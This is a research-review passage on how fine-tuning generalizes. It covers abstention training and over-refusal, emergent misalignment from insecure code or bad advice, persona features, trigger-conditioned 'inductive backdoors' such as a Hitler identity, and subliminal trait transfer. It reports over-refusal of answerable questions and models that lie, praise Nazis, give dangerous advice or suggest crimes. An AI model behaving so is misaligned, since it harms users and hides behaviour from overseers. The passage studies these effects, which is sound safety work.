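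Some evidence for this comes from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Zhang and colleagues compared the questions each pretrained model got right with those it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had higher average perplexity in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was often small, but for the seven-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the average was 116 for the questions it got wrong and 22 for those it got right.

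Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in the activations. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they examined the features that a sparse autoencoder finds at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 80 points. Some features separated the two groups well for all four kinds of entity, and the best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another was active on the correct names, "Michael Jordan" and "12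 Angry Men".

These autoencoders came from the pretrained model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the smallest chat model along the "unknown" direction, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Steering along the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

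This is good evidence that chat training made use of a signal from pretraining. It does not show how far the effects of a particular training set will spread, because Ferrando and colleagues steered a chat model whose training was finished. They also needed steering vectors about twice as long as the activations they added them to.

Recognizing names can't be the whole explanation either. Mice and cats are familiar to any language model, so a question about why mice catch cats should not activate a feature for unknown entities. Refusals of such questions must come from another signal, perhaps one that tracks doubt about the claim, or from a general tendency to refuse. All three of Zhang and colleagues' models did refuse questions about invented things somewhat more often than questions with false premises. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in Qwen3-8B.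 After abstention training on trivia, the model declined 94.5% of questions about made-up entities but only 67.6% of questions with false premises.

### What the rest of the training set teaches

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what a model should learn from questions beyond its knowledge. For a familiar question, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, and fine-tuning can use that link. For an unfamiliar question there is little to use, but the model can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess":

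P_unf = the distribution P(y) that minimizes the total loss over the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on its best blind guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar. In ordinary fine-tuning, that guess is the mix of answers in the training examples that were unfamiliar to the model. If half of those examples have the answer B and half have C, the best blind guess is B half the time and C half the time.

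Experiments with Llama-2-7B tested the prediction. A question counted as more unfamiliar the worse the pretrained model did on it when given a few examples of the task. One model was trained on MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. Another was trained on a set in which the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the target. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved toward an even split between B and C.

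Kang and colleagues then compared three training sets of trivia questions. The model trained only on correct answers made up more answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more instead. The third set had as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and the resulting model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Anyone forecasting from the number of "I don't know" labels would have expected the second and third sets to produce the same behavior.

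The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, or 5p − 3. If abstaining also scores −3, guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If abstaining scores 0, guessing is better only when p is above 60%. As this predicts, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

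All the test questions in these experiments came from the same source as the training questions. The results explain how a model chooses between answering and abstaining, but they don't show whether the choice carries over to other kinds of question.

The ordinary answers in a training set can matter as much as the refusals. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) took about 3,500 general requests and answers from a crowdsourced collection and broke the answers into separate claims. To check whether the pretrained Qwen3-4B could recall a claim, they had another model write five questions about it and sampled two answers to each from Qwen. They counted a claim as known if Qwen gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to at most two. The other model then rewrote each training answer without the unknown claims, or turned it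 into a refusal if too little was left.

In one comparison, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts, the number of refusals (302) and the number of full answers (1,777) the same. They varied only the share of factual claims in the full answers that were known. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the other biographies |
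|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models included 302 refusals, but two of the models hardly ever refused. This fits Kang and colleagues' account. Training on full answers that contained facts the model could not recall led it to produce such facts, and this seems to have outweighed the effect of the refusals. The average training answer also shrank, from 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the last, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

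### When abstention depends on an instruction

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi trained models on trivia, math and requests for longer answers, and made a quarter of the math problems unanswerable. In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a test of unanswerable math problems rose from 5.5% to 78.1%. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and the other half did not. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, abstention did not carry over, and accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

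The result is surprising because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that abstention was tied to the instruction, and they advise developers to include such an instruction in the system prompt. They describe the experiment briefly and don't name the model or the test set, so the experiment needs repeating.

The training method may be part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces already. With the instruction, the model would sometimes have abstained and earned a reward, but without it the model may never have abstained, leaving no abstentions to reinforce. Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids this problem because the demonstrations contain the refusals. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

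Other models have learned to abstain without an instruction to do so. Becker and colleagues used prompts that ask for a person's bio, and the replacement variant of R-Tuning uses a plain question-and-answer format. In both cases the training prompts also had no special instruction, so the training and test conditions matched.

Many successes in this field come from tests that include a cue. The main version of R-Tuning adds a question at test time about whether the model is sure of its answer, followed by the words "I am" for it to complete. An, Lou and colleagues invite the model to say "I don't know" in both the training and test prompts, and the test prompts also contain three example refusals. These results show that abstention can transfer across topics when the cue is present, but like the goblin habit, it can still depend on the prompt used in training.

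### Over-refusal and conflicting labels

Over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama-3-8B on ParaRel using R-Tuning. On new ParaRel questions, the share it answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5%, which might be acceptable in exchange for fewer errors. Testing only on ParaRel would have missed the much larger losses on other datasets. The share fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

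The choice of training questions seems to matter a great deal. An, Lou and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model but trained it on TriviaQA instead of ParaRel. Both studies report a helpfulness score that combines how many known questions the model still answers correctly with how many of its answers are correct. On SciQ, this score was 69.9 after training on TriviaQA and 32.1 after training on ParaRel. The studies differ in other ways, including how they judged answers. But ParaRel questions cover only a small set of relations, such as birthplace or employer, so the model may have learned too narrow a notion of which questions it can answer.

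Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute over-refusal to conflicting labels. Two questions can produce nearly identical activations even though the model answers only one correctly. That question keeps its answer as the training label while the other is labeled "I don't know", so the model is trained to respond differently to nearly identical activations. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs in standard abstention data.

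They also found that labels can go out of date during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and with confidence, then looked at the MMLU questions on which it had given the correct answer a probability below one half. That probability rose for 69% of them, so the model may be learning to answer some questions while its training data still labels them "I don't know". The size of this problem is uncertain, because the 69% includes rises of any size and the figure on TriviaQA was only 12% to 23%.

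To fix this, Zhu and colleagues drop the unknown questions that the model starts to get right. From the rest, they keep the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B after training on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The training data did not include Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries. The model refused to answer the questions that the table does not count as right or wrong.

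| Method | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Natural Questions right | Natural Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.8% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 53.9% | 20.8% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Standard abstention training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| Selected training data | 43.5% | 10.9% | 19.0% | 27.5% |

Zhu and colleagues report that their selection reduces over-refusal, but on TriviaQA the model answered slightly fewer questions correctly with it than without it. Their combined score improved because the number of wrong answers fell by more than the number of correct ones.

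The results on Natural Questions are worse. After standard abstention training, the model refused 57% of the questions, but only 40% of the answers it gave were right, the same as before training. The original model would have done as well by refusing at random. Fine-tuning itself caused part of the problem, since a copy trained on ordinary answers got only 21.0% right and 48.5% wrong. Telling the original model that it could say "I don't know" worked better, with 45% of its answers right.

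An, Lou and colleagues choose training data by looking inside the model. They fit a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from a question's activation x whether the model will answer correctly. The probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and its boundary is where w·x + b = 0. The distance of a question from the boundary is

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

For the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, barely better than chance. An, Lou and colleagues discard these questions and train on the quarter farthest from the boundary, labeling each question by the side it falls on. Their reliability score combines performance on questions the model should answer and questions it should decline. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 after training on the farthest quarter and 73.2 after training on the nearest. On Natural Questions, the scores were 61.6 and 58.0. Cleaner labels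 helped, but even the nearest quarter, which had the noisiest labels, worked fairly well, so noise near the boundary can explain only part of the failures elsewhere.

An and Xu changed the training method instead, using a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question ten times and says each time whether it is sure. It earns a reward for saying "sure" when its answer is one of at least five with the same meaning, and for saying "unsure" otherwise. It earns another reward for a correct answer. After this training on ParaRel, Llama-3-8B answered 61.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning. An and Xu also compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more directly, with the same training data for both and labels based on how much the model's answers varied. The model answered 24.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly after fine-tuning and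 47.3% after reinforcement learning, a difference that a forecast based only on the model and the data would have missed.

Abstention can also spread to requests that need no particular knowledge. Becker and colleagues' model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, and most of the 30 were requests for creative writing. In another test, half the questions were answerable and half asked about nonexistent things. The model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. The reported precision implies that it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 24%, so most of the apparent improvement came from refusing more questions of both kinds.

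Signals of familiarity can also change with the prompt. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models documents from a search system along with each question. When all the documents were irrelevant, the models declined to answer questions that they could answer without documents. R-Tuning made this worse, but it improved when the training prompts also contained relevant and irrelevant documents and the target was a refusal only if neither the model nor the documents could supply the answer. An, Lou and colleagues saw a similar effect in their probe. After Qwen3-8B read a relevant passage and then a distracting one, the probe's confidence that the model could identify Anakin Skywalker fell from 0.98 to 0.59.

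### How many examples it takes

The evidence that abstention spreads comes from experiments with thousands of examples. An, Lou and colleagues come closest to plotting abstention against the number of examples, since they varied how much of their TriviaQA data they kept. The counts below are calculated from the size of the dataset, and the scores are for Qwen3-8B's abstention on questions it could not answer.

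| Training examples (approximate) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,850 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| 9,700 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| 19,400 | 77.4 | 71.3 |
| 38,800 | 75.6 | 70.9 |
| 58,200 | 75.0 | 70.4 |

Each larger set also includes questions closer to the probe's boundary, so the curve reflects both more data and noisier labels. On Natural Questions, the curve is almost flat. Any steep rise in abstention with the number of examples must therefore occur below 4,850, a range An and colleagues did not test. Becker and colleagues used fewer examples, with 302 refusals among 2,079, but did not vary the number.

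Two results hint that less might be enough. When Wang, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the rate of wrong answers to trivia questions dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, before the rate of correct answers had risen much. An, Lou and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, without further training, declined 78.4% of questions about made-up entities when its prompt contained an instruction and six examples, three of them refusals. Neither result shows that fine-tuning on a dozen refusals would teach a model to abstain on new topics, or that the model would still answer the questions it should.

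### What would have predicted each outcome

A grade 1 forecast would have worked well for Kang and colleagues' models. It requires only the training labels and a test of the pretrained model on each training question. The labels on the questions that the pretrained model fails show how the fine-tuned model is likely to respond to other unfamiliar questions from the same source. To forecast Becker and colleagues' result, a developer would also have to check how many claims in the ordinary answers the pretrained model can recall, which takes many queries but no fine-tuning.

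Abstention depended on an instruction, which no measure of the model's knowledge would have shown. Before training, a developer could have measured how often the model abstained without that instruction. If reinforcement learning failed because there were no abstentions to reinforce, a rate near zero would have been a warning.

Over-refusal on new datasets is harder to forecast, and good results in the training domain are a poor guide to it. A probe like An, Lou and colleagues' could be run on questions from the new dataset before any fine-tuning. If the probe classes many more questions as unknown than the model gets wrong, over-refusal is likely. An, Lou and colleagues used their probe only to select training data, so its value as a forecast is unknown. The probe would also give the same forecast for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although in An and Xu's comparison one method produced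 nearly twice the share of correct answers on TriviaQA as the other.

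## Narrow examples that change a model's persona

Developers who train a model to abstain want it to do so beyond the training examples. In the experiments below, researchers trained models on one kind of bad answer, or on odd but harmless answers, and were surprised when the models changed in ways the examples did not show. Several of these researchers explain the change as a shift of persona, in which fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model had already learned to imitate in pretraining.

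### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

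The rate of such answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterward because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out this gap in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but they also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Misalignment rose on all six of their tests, and it rose most on deception, by 23.1 percentage points.

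Betley and colleagues also trained on subsets of 2,000 and 500 insecure programs, repeating them so that the total amount of training stayed the same. Fewer distinct programs led to less misalignment, and with 500 the effect was much weaker.

Two control datasets help identify the cause. One contained secure code. The other had the same insecure answers as the original, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user makes an assistant seem malicious, while supplying it to a teacher who asked for it does not. A forecaster who read only the answers would have predicted the same outcome for both insecure-code datasets.

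Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational control did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1. After training on it, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but it did so 7.1% of the time when the researchers presented each question as preparation for a class. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. With the same class framing, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%, so the stated educational purpose removed nearly all of the effect in GPT-4o but partly hid it in GPT-4.1.

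### Bad advice

The effect is awkward to study with insecure code, because models trained on it often answer ordinary questions incoherently or with more code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead built datasets of harmful advice, including 6,000 examples each on risky investments and extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their results, reporting that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on such advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. A LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect.

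Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran a broader version of this experiment on GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math, and wrote three sets of answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. In every field, training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user wanted money quickly.

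Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, which were often exaggerated, such as advice never to see a doctor. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the grader counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on the obviously wrong data gave more of them. Even so, a developer who removes only the most obvious errors from a dataset cannot assume the rest are harmless.

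The OpenAI team also produced the effect without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning in which a grader scored a reasoning model's own answers and rewarded the wrong ones. A score carries far less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly misaligned in many of the fields tested. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

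Language models wrote almost all of the bad advice, so hidden traces of those models in the text might have contributed to the misalignment. To avoid this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted answers to the same questions, though to a lesser degree. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues likewise saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after a few steps of training GPT-4o on harmless human text. Some of what tests record as a new persona may just be damage to the model's earlier safety training.

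### The persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations over pretraining text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model along each of the top 1,000 features. Ten stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned versions behave better.

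The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others track sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The team proposes that a model learns many characters from pretraining text, and that strengthening a toxic or sarcastic one makes wrong advice about cars more probable, which the training rewards, but also changes what the model says about money, women and world domination.

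Steering is good evidence that these features can produce the behavior, and that the fine-tuned models depend on them to some extent. The team also reports that the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the feature by looking at fine-tuned models of the same kind. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this weakness by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions.

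Narrow training can also produce different bad personas. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a "sarcasm in fiction" feature and led to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Models trained on code mentioned control and privacy violations more often, and models trained on advice recommended harmful things to users. A forecast that a model will "become misaligned" would not specify which of these behaviors to expect.

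The change appeared easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

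Later work makes the reversal look less complete. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, far more than the earlier 120. It then passed the standard tests, but when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They found that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the two datasets. The earlier realignment may therefore have been fast partly because the model was learning to write longer or shorter answers.

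### Eras and identities

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) used answers that are individually harmless, unlike the recognizably bad answers in the datasets so far. A model trained to give outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, trained on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, behaved as if it were in early 20th-century Germany. The bird dataset has only 208 examples and the city dataset 362, according to the catalog in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

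An even smaller dataset gave a model a specific identity. It has 90 personal questions with answers that fit the life of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for favorite composer. Each prompt asks the model to put its answer between a start marker and an end marker. Betley, Cocola and colleagues mixed these examples with 3,000 ordinary questions and answers that lack this instruction. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. When a prompt contained the formatting instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. The change spread beyond the traits in the 90 training answers, none of which was itself harmful, but the model behaved normally when the prompt lacked the instruction.

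In another experiment, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the sequels, where the robot protects people, along with dates from those films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it instead adopted the goals of the killer Terminator in that film. The training examples contained no such goals, so the model drew on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

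These results are the closest natural counterpart to the planted acacia preference described at the start. A small set of answers picks out an entity the model knows about, and the model's behavior then reflects other facts about that entity. The results also show why tests for emergent misalignment should not be limited to models trained on harmful data. Other researchers have produced it with 200 crude answers about excrement and with about 5,000 unpopular aesthetic preferences.

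### How many examples, and what share

These cases suggest that no single minimum number of examples holds across datasets. Ninety biographical answers were enough to make a model adopt Hitler's identity, while 500 insecure programs had only a weak effect. The counts are hard to compare because the Hitler model trained on its data seven times and the insecure-code model usually trained only once. The content also differs. The biographical answers can all point to one person, but an insecure program could come from a malicious or a careless assistant, so it may take many more programs to favor the malicious explanation.

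Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show more directly when a change appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved them while training open models on 5,400 insecure programs, in batches of 128. After eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code but showed no significant misalignment. In the other runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came after roughly 1,500 to 4,600 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training too long, and that stopping early usually avoids it with little loss of the skill being trained.

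Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that, in most of their runs, misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the training domain fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on the risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same loss. This steady growth and Schreiber and Goldstein's finding of "no significant misalignment" at an early checkpoint can both be true if the last small improvements in loss cause most of the misalignment. But the early-checkpoint result also depends on how many answers the researchers sampled, and a weak effect could have begun before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect it.

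The share of bad examples matters as well as their number. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature rose at 5% bad data in both fields, when the behavioral tests still detected no misalignment. This rise could serve as an early warning, though a developer would have to fine-tune the model before measuring it.

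Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary chat instead of secure code. On the standard questions, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% misaligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the Python-string system prompt, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. One likely reason for the difference is that code requests and chat requests look little alike, so the model can learn to limit its bad behavior to prompts that resemble the code. When the good and bad examples are both answers to code requests, the model doesn't have that cue. If this is right, the threshold depends as much on what the good examples look like as on how many there are.

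Bad examples also differ in how much they affect misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing 20% of the harmful examples from a dataset could lower the misalignment rate by 5 points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. Anyone going only by the number of bad examples would have predicted a modest fall in both cases.

### Training domain

The OpenAI team's eight advice datasets covered different fields but led to similar amounts of misalignment, and all led to more than insecure code did. The team attributes this gap to differences in how it generated the two kinds of data, and to the insecure-code model's tendency to respond with code, which the team's grader did not count as misaligned.

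Domains differed much more in the larger comparison by Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. Averaged over the models, wrong financial advice produced misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 18% of the time, while insecure code and flawed math answers produced none. On GPT-4o, however, wrong math answers had caused misalignment about as often as other bad advice. A dataset's subject is therefore a poor predictor by itself, because two math datasets can differ in how their answers are wrong and in which model they are tested on.

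The ranking also depends on what the researchers count as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test items from the training domain. Like Liu and colleagues, they scored each increase as a share of the largest possible increase. Insecure code, which had a perfect score on the standard questions, raised discrimination by 0.18. The flawed math data raised deception by 0.31. Averaged across the eight behaviors, a dataset of sycophantic answers had more than twice the effect of the wrong financial advice, but it led to a slightly lower rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions. The standard questions and the eight-behavior average ranked the two datasets differently in 21% of pairs.

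### Model size and failed replications

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the insecure-code result in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on secure and insecure code, then repeated each run with a different random seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three other models were affected in only one run, and seven in neither. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, and they suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters.

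That threshold can't apply to emergent misalignment in general, since training on bad advice had already caused it in a model with 14 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. The table gives the average change in misaligned behavior for each of their models across all 13 datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average change |
|---|---|---|
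| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, possibly because the LoRA did not reach the mechanism that most of its layers use instead of ordinary attention to pass information between tokens. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the table can't be used to judge how much a second run would differ. The two runs by Schreiber and Goldstein often did differ.

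A model-size threshold for misalignment means little unless the dataset is specified. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9% of the time, but training on insecure code had no effect on the larger model. Averaged over the 13 datasets in the table, the smaller model changed slightly more than the larger one.

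How well a model behaves initially may be a better predictor than its size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better scores before training deteriorated more, even after adjusting for size. They admit that this may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning of any kind. A model that starts with a better score also has more room to get worse.

### Traits carried by unrelated numbers

In all these cases, the training answers are related in meaning to the result, even if the relation is visible only in hindsight. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a form of transfer without such a relation and named it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt that tells it to love an animal, then continues lists of random-looking three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. In the original experiments, this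 filter removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A "student" model trained on the rest, without the teacher's system prompt, often comes to favor the same animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 number lists per animal. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favorite animal was. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Preferences for eagles and owls also transferred, but a preference for dolphins did not.

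The numbers contain a signal that a person could not read. At certain points in a list, the teacher's preference makes it choose a different digit than the student would have. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which masking these tokens during training eliminated the transfer. Such small differences in probability can transfer the trait only to a model with nearly the same weights, which fits the finding by Cloud and colleagues that the trait did not pass between models built on different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in small models, the teacher's choice of first number became less evenly spread as transfer improved over the course of pretraining. A statistician might notice from that pattern that the numbers were unusual, but could hardly tell that the teacher preferred dogs.

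Subliminal learning is also fragile. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, it was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which differed by animal, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also usually vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA. This conclusion is secure only for open models, because the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that emergent misalignment from bad advice spread about as much with LoRA as when they trained all the weights.

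### What a careful reader could have guessed

A person who reads the data closely could predict some of these outcomes. Anyone who finds thousands of pieces of harmful health advice will expect the model to give harmful health advice, and since 2025 has had reason to expect worse. No single answer in the Hitler dataset identifies him, but someone who read all 90 together and asked whom they describe could probably name him. An attentive reader might also notice that the formatting instruction appears only with these answers and not with the other 3,000, and predict that it would act as a trigger.

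The effect of the bird names is harder to predict. The names are noticeably old, but the data fit a model that has learned an antiquated vocabulary for birds just as well as one that answers as if the telegraph were new. For the insecure code, the same training data called for different forecasts for different models. A prediction of broad misalignment would have been right for GPT-4o and wrong for most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

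*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) assembled a collection of datasets with unexpected effects and tested how well an auditor could guess them. A judge compared the auditor's proposals for each dataset with what happened. The best proposal matched fully for 19.1% of the datasets, partly for 36.9%, and weakly or not at all for the remaining 44%. The effects of ordinary training sets should be easier to guess, since this collection was designed to have surprising ones.

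A forecaster would do better to ask where the number lists came from, since reading them more carefully would not help. A forecaster who knew that a wolf-loving copy of the same model wrote the numbers could easily guess the student's new preference, but that guess would still be incomplete. In experiments with 30 favorite colors, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student often became more likely to name colors related to the teacher's favorite, as well as the favorite itself.

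## Why training on one kind of prompt changes answers to another

Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars can change what a model says about money because the model uses the same weights for both answers. For a single small training step, a short calculation gives the size of this side effect and helps explain why training would favor a broad change over a narrow one. The calculation does not show what the two kinds of prompt have in common inside a real model. Domingues and colleagues call that question open, partly because researchers have studied the competing explanations in setups too different to compare.

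### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model with weights θ responds to a prompt x with a single number f(x), and the training target is y. A real language model outputs probabilities for tokens, but one number is enough to show how the effect arises. Training lowers the squared error ½(y − f(x))². The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the output rises as that weight increases. One training step with step size η changes the weights by

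Δθ = η × (y − f(x)) × ∇f(x).

To find the effect on another prompt x′, multiply each weight's change by that weight's influence on f(x′) and add up the results:

Δf(x′) ≈ η × (y − f(x)) × [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

The side effect is therefore the step size, times the error on the training prompt, times the inner product of the two prompts' gradients. The inner product is large and positive when the weight changes that raise one output also raise the other. It is zero when the outputs depend on separate weights, or when the effects of the weights they share cancel out. If the model already gives the target answer, the error is zero and the step leaves the model unchanged.

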